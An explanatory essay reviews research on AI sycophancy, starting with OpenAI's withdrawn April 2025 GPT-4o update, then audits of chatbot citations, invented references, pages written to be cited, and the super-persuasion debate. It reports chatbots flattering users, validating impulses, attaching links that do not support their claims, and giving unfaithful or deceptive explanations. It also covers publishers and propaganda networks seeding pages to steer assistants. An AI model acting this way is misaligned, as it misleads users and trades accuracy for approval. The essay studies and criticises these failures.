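On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

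The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users' approval also helped the update pass its review. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the good results with users. It later called this "the wrong call". If a model learns to please people in ways that don't help them, asking whether they are pleased will not reveal the problem. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before a release, and to block a release over a model's behaviour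 even when the user figures look good.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour agreement more than ratings by somebody else, because the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Someone with a mistaken belief tends to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while a hired rater who doesn't hold the belief has less reason to. The conjecture fits the GPT-4o episode but doesn't explain it conclusively, because OpenAI gave no figures that separate the effect of these ratings from that of the other changes. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products, and doubt only that the 2024 study shows much about training on hired raters' feedback.

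### What sycophancy does to users' beliefs

If people like agreement more than accuracy, companies that train on ratings will keep producing sycophantic models. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and left the fourth unchanged. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to change its answers to factual questions, the version told to prioritize accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, the unchanged version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

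Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the versions, and 198 others got feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. On this evidence, a company that followed ratings would avoid a model that keeps disagreeing with users, but would have no reason to keep making it more flattering. The participants probably disliked being contradicted. They weren't rejecting accuracy itself, because the policy questions had no correct answers and the accuracy scores came from a separate test.

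Naveed and Fain detected no difference among the four versions in how often people changed their opinions or how good the final emails were. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so they could have missed modest effects. People who talked to the accurate version were more likely than those who talked to the ordinary one to end up less confident, which may be a reasonable response to hearing good objections.

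A chatbot can also make people overconfident without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. After each guess, a chatbot gave another example that fitted the real rule. If the chatbot answered the narrower guess with 8-10-12, the example was correct but taught the person nothing, because it fitted both the guess and the real rule.

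Someone who assumes that the examples are random should take 8-10-12 as strong support for her guess, since few random sets of even numbers would go up by two. But if the chatbot picks examples to suit her guess, it would have offered 8-10-12 whether or not she was right, so the example has a likelihood ratio of 1. Batista and Griffiths prove that a perfectly rational person with no bias towards her own ideas will grow more confident without getting any closer to the truth if she doesn't know how the chatbot picks its examples.

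Of the people who got random examples, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, about the same as the 8.4% who found it when the chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as deliberately sycophantic ones did. When the researchers told the chatbot to make people feel clever but not how to choose examples, 11.8% found the rule, so the poor result had more to do with which examples people saw than with praise. The game is artificial, though, because people could learn about the rule only from the chatbot's examples.

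*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) was a much broader study and found nearly the opposite. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then some talked to a chatbot and others decided without one. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% expected such advice to drive people with opposite leanings further apart.

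Talking to the chatbot brought participants closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. People who had talked to it were also somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not drive them apart compared with having no chatbot. Participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable, which is consistent with Naveed and Fain's finding that extra flattery does not increase approval.

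The chatbots in these decisions slanted their advice but still supplied facts and some opposing arguments, which people in the number game had no chance to hear. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people with opposite leanings moved closer together when the chatbot gave more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments. They suggest that people expect a chatbot to side with them and so give its support less weight. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than the rest, which fits this explanation, since they would know better what to expect.

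Discounting a model's answers for flattery works only when the amount of flattery is what the user is used to. Users who had learned how far to trust the old GPT-4o would have trusted the April update too much, at least for the few days before OpenAI withdrew it, and the company had not announced any change.

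## Citations and explanations that do not support the answer

Many assistants now attach links to their answers, so someone who suspects a chatbot of flattering her can look at its sources. A link gives her better grounds for believing the answer only if the linked page supports it and she reads the page. Recent audits have found many links to pages that don't support the answer. People trust answers more when they have links, but they seldom open the links.

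### How an answer gets its links

Most assistants that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant pages and a language model then writes an answer with text from those pages in its input. Suppose Ada asks such an assistant how building the tram line would affect the shops on her high street.

1. The system turns her question into one or more searches.
2. It collects the pages that the searches return and picks out passages that seem to match the question.
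3. The model writes an answer, drawing on the passages and on what it learned in training.
4. The system attaches links. In some designs the model marks which page it is using as it writes, and in others a separate program looks for a page that matches the finished sentence.

When a system searches before answering, the search can return a poor page. The model can also add a figure from its training that appears on none of the pages, and the system can still attach a link to that figure. A model that writes references without searching produces authors, titles and journals the way it produces any other text, by predicting likely words.

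Suppose the assistant tells Ada that tram works have reduced high-street shops' trade by 30%, and cites a source. The source could fail to support this claim in four ways.

| Failure | What is behind the link | How Ada could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Nothing, because the article does not exist | Open the link or search for the title |
| Real source without the claim | A council report on tram noise, with no figures for trade | Read the report |
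| Unreliable source | The 30% figure, on a site that looks like a local newspaper but belongs to opponents of the tram | Find out who runs the site and where the figure came from |
| Fair source used selectively | A sound study of eight streets, in which trade fell 30% on the worst-hit street and 6% on average | Read the whole study and compare it with others |

Software can catch an invented article by looking it up in a database, and can often catch a claim that is missing from the cited page by comparing the sentence with the page. That comparison would not catch selective use of a source, which is a form of paltering (misleading people with true statements), because it would only confirm that a quoted figure, such as 30%, is on the page.

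### Invented references

Early chatbots often invented references. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) describes tests by Agrawal and colleagues in which the error rate fell from over 70% with GPT-3 to under 50% with GPT-4.

Some newer research systems invent almost no references, but a real reference can still be useless. *BizSage* (2026) compares the citations in twenty literature surveys from each of several systems. The paper's own system, also called BizSage, produced 894 citations and invented none, while two rivals invented five and two. But about 40% of the real citations from one rival, InternAgent-1.5, were to work in unrelated fields, a problem that checking only whether references exist would not catch.

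Asking a model for references can lead it to invent them. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that no model gave citations unless prompted to. Naser also trained a simple program to recognise invented references from their wording alone. Given one invented and one real reference, it picked out the invented one about 88% of the time.

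Invented references have also reached published papers, where readers have more reason to assume that somebody checked. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences. The share with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. The paper also describes a survey of researchers in which 87% said they always verify citations from AI, yet 42% copy reference entries without checking them.

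Automated audits can exaggerate how many citations are invented. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers led to nothing. The second version corrects this figure because the audit program had read the references from PDF files, where a lost space can make a real identifier look invented.

### Audits of news and search answers

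For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries to test the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025 the broadcasters asked the assistants 30 common questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

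The journalists found examples of every kind of failure in the table. Three of the assistants produced plausible links to pages that did not exist. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF detailed figures for China's exports, but many of them were not in either source it cited. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech site that the Czech army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy when asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, and none of these sources mentioned that changes to the constitution had let him stay. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

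Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. The test may have made Gemini look worse than it was in ordinary use, because each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often responded by attributing claims to the broadcaster without linking to it. The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, since they compete with assistants for readers and were judging how assistants used their work.

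The share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's tests fell from 51% in its earlier round to 37% in the later one. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but companies have replaced many of the models since then.

Two newer audits cover AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered trending searches in March and April 2026, then used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the cited pages. Of all the claims, 11.0% lacked proper support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, at least one page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed about 1.4%. For example, one overview described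 the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although its own source explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it.

The true rate may be lower, because the program could not read social media posts. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also failed the check only because the cited page had changed before the researchers saved it.

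Agnoli, Barna and colleagues got a much worse result in *Does the Citation Matter?* (September 2026). They entered 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a set OpenAI built to test chatbots, and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements they could check. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview told a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

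Health was one of the best topics in the earlier audit, with 95% of claims supported, but the two teams used different questions and measured support differently. Xu and colleagues had only 74 overviews about health, all from trending searches, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described complicated cases. Xu and colleagues split sentences into single facts and accepted support from any page cited in the overview. Agnoli and colleagues checked longer statements, which can fail because of one unsupported detail, and seem to have compared each statement with only the pages attached to it. Xu and colleagues' figure is probably closer to the support rate for short answers to popular questions, while Agnoli and colleagues' figure may be closer for answers to someone who types in a long account of her symptoms.

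Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Overviews with citations scored 39.2% for accuracy and completeness, and those without scored 40.4%. Overviews whose citations supported more of their statements did not score higher either. This could mean that the model answers mostly from its training and the links have little influence on what it writes. But overviews lost most of their points by leaving things out, which even perfect citations would not prevent. The system also omitted citations more often on high-risk questions. Scores on these questions tended to be higher because many were about emergencies, where overviews usually gave the right advice. The comparison therefore doesn't show that unsupported statements are as likely to be true as supported ones.

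Some audits look at the quality of the sources instead. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, tested seven chatbots on questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims even after it had published articles correcting them, so the existence of a better source doesn't always help.

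### Trust in answers with citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether people trust an answer more just because it has citations. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer. Each group's answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some groups, the citations were pages Google returned for the text of the answer. For others, they were random pages the system had found for someone else's question.

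Citations raised trust even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. A random page has a likelihood ratio of 1, so citing it should not have changed anyone's trust in the answer. Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number, but they did this for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, so a citation to an unrelated page could raise trust without being checked.

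People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or begun to doubt it because of what they saw. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

More people say they follow links in everyday use. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. But people often overstate their own habits, and someone who clicks now and then still leaves most answers unchecked. In a field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. More than half the pages they cited carried advertising, so losing visitors costs publishers some of the money that pays for reporting and checking.

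Reeves (2026) reports in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* that trust in an answer also depends on which news organisations it cites. This is a sensible criterion if the organisation published the claim. If it didn't, the assistant is using the organisation's reputation to support a claim the organisation never checked. The organisation may also lose trust because of the error, since 42% of British adults told the BBC that they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of it contained mistakes.

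### Explanations written to order

An assistant can also support an answer by explaining it. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the probability the model gave to each answer. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. They judged accuracy better when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's probabilities, so that the wording expressed doubt when the probability was low.

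Explanations can also make people believe false verdicts. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) showed people news headlines that an AI had labelled true or false. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, and more than wrong labels with no explanation. They were less convincing when their reasons were irrelevant to the headline.

In *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) ask whether explanations of a system's recommendations are factual, meaning that they contain no false statements, and faithful, meaning that they reflect how the system really made its choices.

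Their invented examples concern the film *The Bourne Identity*. One system tells a fan of *Casino Royale* that she will like it "because it is also in Paris". This explanation is not factual, because *Casino Royale* is not set there. Another system tells a James Bond fan that it recommended the film because the hero is a spy. That is true of the hero, but the system used no information about what films are about. It recommended the film because other people who liked Bond had liked it, so the explanation is factual but unfaithful.

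The same thing could happen in Ada's feed. A label might give her interest in local shops as the reason she is seeing a post, and she may have that interest and the post may be about local shops. But if the system chose the post because it predicted that she would reply, the label would hide the fact she most needs to judge how much weight to give the post's position. Maes and colleagues accept simple explanations that leave out inessential details, but they warn that platforms have a motive to make explanations persuasive, and that a language model can write a plausible one without access to the system's workings.

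The distinction also applies to citations. A link is factual if the page contains the claim, and faithful if the assistant used that page to reach its answer. Even the relevant links in the experiment by Ding and colleagues were unfaithful, because the system searched for them after the chatbot had answered. A reader who opens such a page and finds good evidence still has good grounds for the claim. But if she doesn't open it, the link gives her little reason to believe the claim, because a search can often find a page that agrees with an answer even when the answer is false.

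### Pages written to be cited

A citation in an answer can bring a publisher readers and prestige, so publishers have started to write for assistants as they used to write for search engines. Marketers call the result "AI visibility", and *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) is about how to measure it. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, which reports the EBU's findings to people who promote websites, carries a banner about how to become the source that AI cites.

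Retrieval systems look for passages that match a question, so a publisher who wants a page to appear in generated answers can use a likely question as a heading and answer it in a short paragraph that makes sense alone. The publisher can also add labels to the page's code that identify each part for software. In 2024 Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues reported that adding statistics, quotations and references could make a page up to 40% more visible in generated answers. Careful writers already include these things, and readers benefit from them. But they make a page more visible whether or not its claims are true, so publishers of false claims have the same reason to add them.

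Chatbots are easiest to manipulate on subjects that few web pages cover. Landymore (2026) recounts in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users he was a champion hot-dog eater. Nobody else had written about his eating, so no page contradicted him. Landymore also reports that the company Podqi tested chatbots by asking where to buy 151 brands. Risky shops, such as copies of real retailers' sites, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, most often for small brands. More than half of those answers recommended the risky shop.

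Researchers disagree about whether propaganda networks succeed in manipulating chatbots. The Pravda network publishes huge numbers of pro-Russian articles on sites that few people visit, so some researchers suspected that it writes for machines. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found such claims in only 5% of the answers they collected from four chatbots, and references to the network in 8%. They concluded that chatbots mostly cite these sites when reliable ones have published little on the question, and that these citations are not good evidence of successful manipulation.

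The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked about particular false stories that the network had spread, so pages from the network were likely to match. That is a fair test of what happens when someone who has heard one of these stories asks about it, but a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter the stories. Neither study can establish what the network's owners intended.

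Commercial arrangements also affect which pages an assistant cites. The British think tank IPPR (2026) found no BBC articles among the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini used for news. AI companies pay some publishers and give them priority, while others block the companies' software. Readers see only the sources that remain, and IPPR warns that the selection can change overnight.

### What a useful citation would show

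When a citation links to a whole page, the reader has to find the relevant part. If the citation instead displayed the supporting passage, copied by software directly from the page, she could see in seconds whether it lacked the claim. A passage written out by the model could contain errors. The EBU's journalists found that Gemini had added words to a quotation.

*Learning from AVA* (2026) describes AVA, an assistant for research on economic development. It draws on a selected collection of documents from institutions such as the World Bank, cites the exact page and declines to answer when it lacks evidence. Users said in interviews that they had found no mismatches between its claims and its sources. One complained that other assistants give "a couple of links at the bottom, and good luck". The interviews show that users liked the page references, but an audit would be needed to check their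 accuracy.

A citation could also show who publishes a source and where its information came from. In one answer about Elon Musk, Gemini attributed a claim to Wikipedia, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. The reader could not tell who had first made the claim or on what evidence. If citations showed where information came from, readers could also see when eight links all repeat one press release and so count as a single source, like Ada's nine posts from one leaflet.

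To expose selective use, an assistant would have to show evidence against its answer. For Ada, this might be the 6% average from the same study, or another study that found no loss of trade. The assistant would need to search for pages that contradict its answer and decide which to include. If it put a fringe objection next to a well-established finding, it would mislead her by making the finding seem more disputed than it is.

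In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to choose the more trustworthy of two answers, one of which was objectively better. People chose the better answer more often if they could see its sources, how well the sources supported it, or how much of the subject it covered. But they also favoured answers that were clear, offered practical advice or fitted what they already knew.

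The Penn State study that McVerry describes tested a verification button. Its 477 participants thought they were trying a new health assistant, which gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, some had to click it before going on, and the rest had neither. The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked it.

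That is far more than the 9.8% of answers that people checked in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. The Penn State participants had more reason to check, because they asked only one question and were supposed to be testing the assistant. Someone who asks ten questions a day may soon stop clicking. But a button that reports whether evidence supports the answer also takes less effort to use than a link, because with a link the user has to read the page and decide.

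Because the health assistant was always wrong, the experiment could not show whether checking would also make people doubt correct answers. That depends on how reliable the button's program is. The program that Agnoli and colleagues used disagreed with human readers on 19 of 100 statements, and it rejected 16 of those that the humans considered supported. A button that used this program would warn people away from many well-supported answers.

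## Whether a good argument is still evidence

People seldom open the links in a chatbot's answer, so they judge it mostly by how carefully written it seems and how convincing its reasons are. Two studies have measured how much careful writing used to reveal about the work behind it, and how much less it reveals now. Philosophers disagree about whether convincing reasons are becoming weaker evidence too.

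### What a cover letter used to show

A freelance programmer who tells an employer that she is excellent gives him little reason to believe it, since a bad programmer can write the same sentence. He learns more if her letter discusses the particular problem in his advertisement, because she must have read it and thought about it. In economist Michael Spence's 1973 model, such effort is informative when it is easier for able workers than for others, so that only able workers find it worthwhile.

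Galdin and Silbert tested this idea in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) using data from Freelancer.com, where workers apply for small jobs with a short letter and a price. They used about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. A language model graded about 1.6 million letters on nine questions, such as whether the writer had understood the goal of the task. The five questions about tailoring counted double, and a letter lost all its tailoring points if it nearly copied another by the same worker. Scores ran from 0 to 18. The researchers also measured the time between opening an advertisement and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

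In that period, workers who spent longer on a letter usually tailored it better. Employers preferred such letters with good reason, since the workers who wrote them were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023 the platform gave some paying members a tool that writes the letter in one click. Its letters scored 11.9 on average, and the ones workers spent longer on scored lower.

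| | Before ChatGPT | Late March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all letters | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help a worker as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result per extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None detected |

Employers had adjusted by 2024, but perhaps not far enough. They still favoured better letters, although these no longer predicted a good result.

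The platform's tool wrote only 14% of applications after ChatGPT's release, though workers could also have used ChatGPT without the platform knowing. Workers who did not use the tool still wrote better letters when they took longer. Their effort probably counted for less because employers could not tell their letters from generated ones.

To estimate who would lose most, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removed the letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to need higher pay, so they are hired less when employers have little to compare except price. Workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability, which made them a poor substitute for letters.

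The simulation describes a market in which letters reveal nothing, so its figures do not measure what happened on Freelancer.com. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a parallel study of the platform, also found that letters had become less informative, but found no evidence of an effect on overall matching rates or wages. The matching results are compatible, because employers can fill as many jobs as before with different people, and total hiring fell by only 1.5% in the simulation. The simulated 5% fall in wages fits the parallel study less well.

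Galdin and Silbert also know job outcomes only for the workers employers hired. An employer who hired someone despite a poor letter may have had another good reason to do so, which would make letters look less informative than they were. Employers elsewhere may also have better alternatives to letters, such as interviews.

### What complex prose used to show

Scientists often take polished, complex writing as a sign of careful research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether it still is one, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in word choice between the rewrites and the originals to detect AI help in later papers. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. As a stand-in for quality,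 they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

Among papers without signs of AI help, more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication, but among papers with such signs, it went with a lower chance. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

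An editor who knew that a model had helped to write a paper could therefore count complex prose slightly against it. If she doesn't know, she learns little from the prose, because the two opposite relationships partly cancel out. The change is widespread. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 21.36 million abstracts and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024, while sentence structure became simpler.

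The reversal doesn't show that AI help makes research worse. Authors in a hurry may rely on a model more heavily, and the detection method misses authors who thoroughly edit the model's text. Publication also depends on reviewers, so part of the reversal may come from reviewers who recognised generated prose and disliked it. The data end in June 2024, before much stronger models arrived.

Losing this sign also has a benefit, because fluent English used to help native speakers regardless of the quality of their research. Authors who started using AI then posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who did not, depending on the archive, and authors with Asian names gained the most. But Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors, with more papers to judge and less to learn from the prose, will rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would hurt newcomers.

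### The super-persuasion argument

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) argues that very persuasive AI would give people undercutting defeaters for beliefs they form through argument, that is, reasons to doubt that the argument supports the belief. Arguments would then lose value as evidence, as cover letters do, even though a reader can see an argument's reasons and an employer cannot see the effort behind a cover letter.

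Suppose the thermometer outside a man's kitchen window reads 25°C, so he believes it is 25°C outside. If his neighbour comes in shivering, he has a reason to think his belief is false. If he learns instead that the thermometer has been stuck at 25 for a week, he has an undercutting defeater. It may well be 25°C, but the reading gives him no reason to think so. If he then tests the thermometer and finds that it works, he can trust the reading again.

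According to the super-persuasion argument, a person's sense that an argument is convincing could become as uninformative as the stuck thermometer. The reasoning can be reconstructed in six steps:

1. Within our lifetimes, AI will become far more persuasive than people.
2. Difficulties in training make it plausible that this AI will not be reliably truthful.
3. It could therefore make false conclusions about as convincing as true ones.
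4. Its arguments will be common, and people will often be unable to tell them from other arguments.
5. If a person knows that many of the arguments she meets would convince her whether or not their conclusions were true, finding an argument convincing gives her much less reason to accept its conclusion.
6. Beliefs that people form through argument therefore face an undercutting defeater.

Some invented figures illustrate how large the effect might be. Suppose half the claims a reader comes across are true, and she cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote the argument for a claim. When people argue for claims, they convince her of 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, so a convincing argument from a person has a likelihood ratio of 3. AI convinces her of 90% of the claims it argues for, whether true or false, so a convincing argument from AI has a ratio of 1.

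| Share of arguments from AI | Likelihood ratio of a convincing argument | Justified confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 75% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 90% | 1.05 | 51% |

The arguments people write are as good in the last row as in the first, but they lose their value to the reader because she can't pick them out. Hard-working applicants on Freelancer.com lost the benefit of their letters in much the same way.

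### Testing the premises

In text conversations, AI has already changed opinions more than champion debaters did, though most of the effect faded within a year. Nobody knows how much more persuasive AI will become. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on future effects as limited and, for personalisation, mixed.

But the conclusion hardly depends on AI becoming far more persuasive. Suppose the AI in the example convinced the reader of only 60% of claims, true or false, which is how often people convince her when they argue for the truth. If AI wrote half the arguments, she should be 60% confident after a convincing one, compared with 58% when the AI convinces her 90% of the time. Most of the damage comes from AI writing so many of the arguments and being equally convincing whether a claim is true or false.

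Truthfulness matters much more. If AI wrote half the arguments, and convinced her of 90% of the true claims but only 10% of the false ones, a convincing argument would justify 83% confidence. She would be better off than if people had written all the arguments. Training that rewards approval or persuasion can push models away from truthfulness. But Costello and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments greatly weakened its promotion of conspiracy theories, while its debunking worked as well as before. Someone who wants to mislead people can leave that instruction out, though, so truthful commercial models would help only with the arguments they write.

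How common AI-generated arguments are depends on where a person looks. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists an "epistemic flood" as a threat, and anonymous posts and comments are easy to flood. A colleague arguing in person may be repeating a chatbot, but she can answer questions and be held to account if she turns out to be wrong, so a defeater that applies to anonymous posts may hardly apply to her.

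Whether a person gets a defeater from how common AI-generated arguments are also depends on what she knows. Someone who has never heard of persuasive AI doesn't have this defeater, although externalists could still say that her grounds have become weaker.

Even readers who know that AI can be persuasive may not take that into account. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that people became more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. In Tomaino's experiments, people did nearly the opposite. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and shifted their views further.

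By its own reasoning, the super-persuasion argument gives a reader who finds it convincing less reason to accept it. This doesn't refute the argument, because the defeater comes in degrees and is weak for a paper that other philosophers have reviewed. But it counts against the extreme version, in which no argument should move anyone, because a reader who accepted that version because of an argument would be going against its advice.

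*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* adds that such systems could encourage motivated reasoning, in which people look for support for what they already want to believe. Someone who hopes the town will reject the tram can keep asking a chatbot for the case against it until one version satisfies her. If the chatbot would have made an equally good case for the tram, finding a satisfying case against it gives her no evidence about which side is right.

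### Who supplies the arguments

In *Sophistry on steroids*, McKenna (2025) thinks that some worries about persuasive AI are overblown, and doubts that AI will ever persuade people much better than other people do, because humans are vigilant about attempts to influence them. That argument relied on earlier studies that found AI about as persuasive as humans, and the experiments with debaters have weakened it. But McKenna's main points don't depend on that argument.

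McKenna deliberately considers a favourable case, in which whoever runs the AI uses it to give people real reasons for a conclusion. Suppose a woman who favours higher taxes on the rich hears good arguments against them from a chatbot, thinks about them and becomes less confident in her view. She has responded to evidence, and it is hard to find anything irrational in that.

Someone might object that she would have formed a more rational view in another way. McKenna answers that hardly anyone can work out most issues alone, so the usual alternative is to ask other people, who also lie and make mistakes. A well-informed and trustworthy friend is a better guide to the fall of the Gaddafi regime in Libya than a chatbot, but a badly informed friend is worse, and few people are well informed about many subjects. McKenna sees no special reason to distrust AI's answers unless it is typically much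 less reliable than people.

McKenna is less sure about an objection based on John Stuart Mill, who thought that a person who knows only her own side of a case knows little even about that side. If everybody relied on AI for summaries and arguments, a society might end up with nobody who understood the reasons for its beliefs. McKenna can imagine this but asks why people would stop examining things for themselves just because a machine can summarise them.

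McKenna worries mainly about the supply of arguments. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of them all, so people depend on what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments" to show them a fair sample. AI resembles the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught people to argue for any conclusion they liked. It will produce an argument that eating meat is wrong, or that it isn't, depending on the request. McKenna thinks only a few companies have the resources to run such systems and produce arguments in bulk. Even if those companies mean well, they could decide which arguments people mostly hear.

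This could mislead people even if every argument were sound. Suppose there are twenty equally good arguments about the tram, ten for and ten against, and Ben hears nine for and one against. He would find no fault in any of them, but would think the case for the tram much stronger than it is. Once he learns that the campaign chose the arguments, he has an undercutting defeater for his view of how the two sides compare, though not for the individual arguments. McKenna's defence of the woman who changed her mind about taxes therefore needs qualifying. She responded well to the reasons she heard, but how much she should have changed her view depends on how those reasons reached her.

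McKenna's assumption that only a few companies can do this no longer holds, since a persuasive model can now run on a laptop. But a few platforms still decide which arguments people see. Competition among many persuaders also doesn't guarantee a fair sample of the arguments, because the side with more money can supply more of them.

McKenna also doubts that rules would settle the matter. Suppose a health service uses chatbots to persuade people to take a new vaccine, under a rule that permits AI persuasion only for true conclusions. People who doubt that the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks would say the health service was breaking the rule. The regulator would then have to take a side in the dispute the chatbots were supposed to help resolve.

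### Plausible answers without evaluation

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, are more concerned that users no longer judge information for themselves. A search engine returns a list of documents and leaves the user to compare them. A chatbot returns a single finished answer, in which the differences between the sources have disappeared. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the resulting condition Epistemia, in which people accept an answer because it sounds plausible and feel that they know something without having judged it.

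According to a passage quoted in *Beyond Epistemia*, this condition persists even when a model's answers are accurate. More truthful AI would therefore solve the problem in the super-persuasion argument but would not remove Epistemia. However, a reliabilist might see no problem with accurate answers that nobody evaluates.

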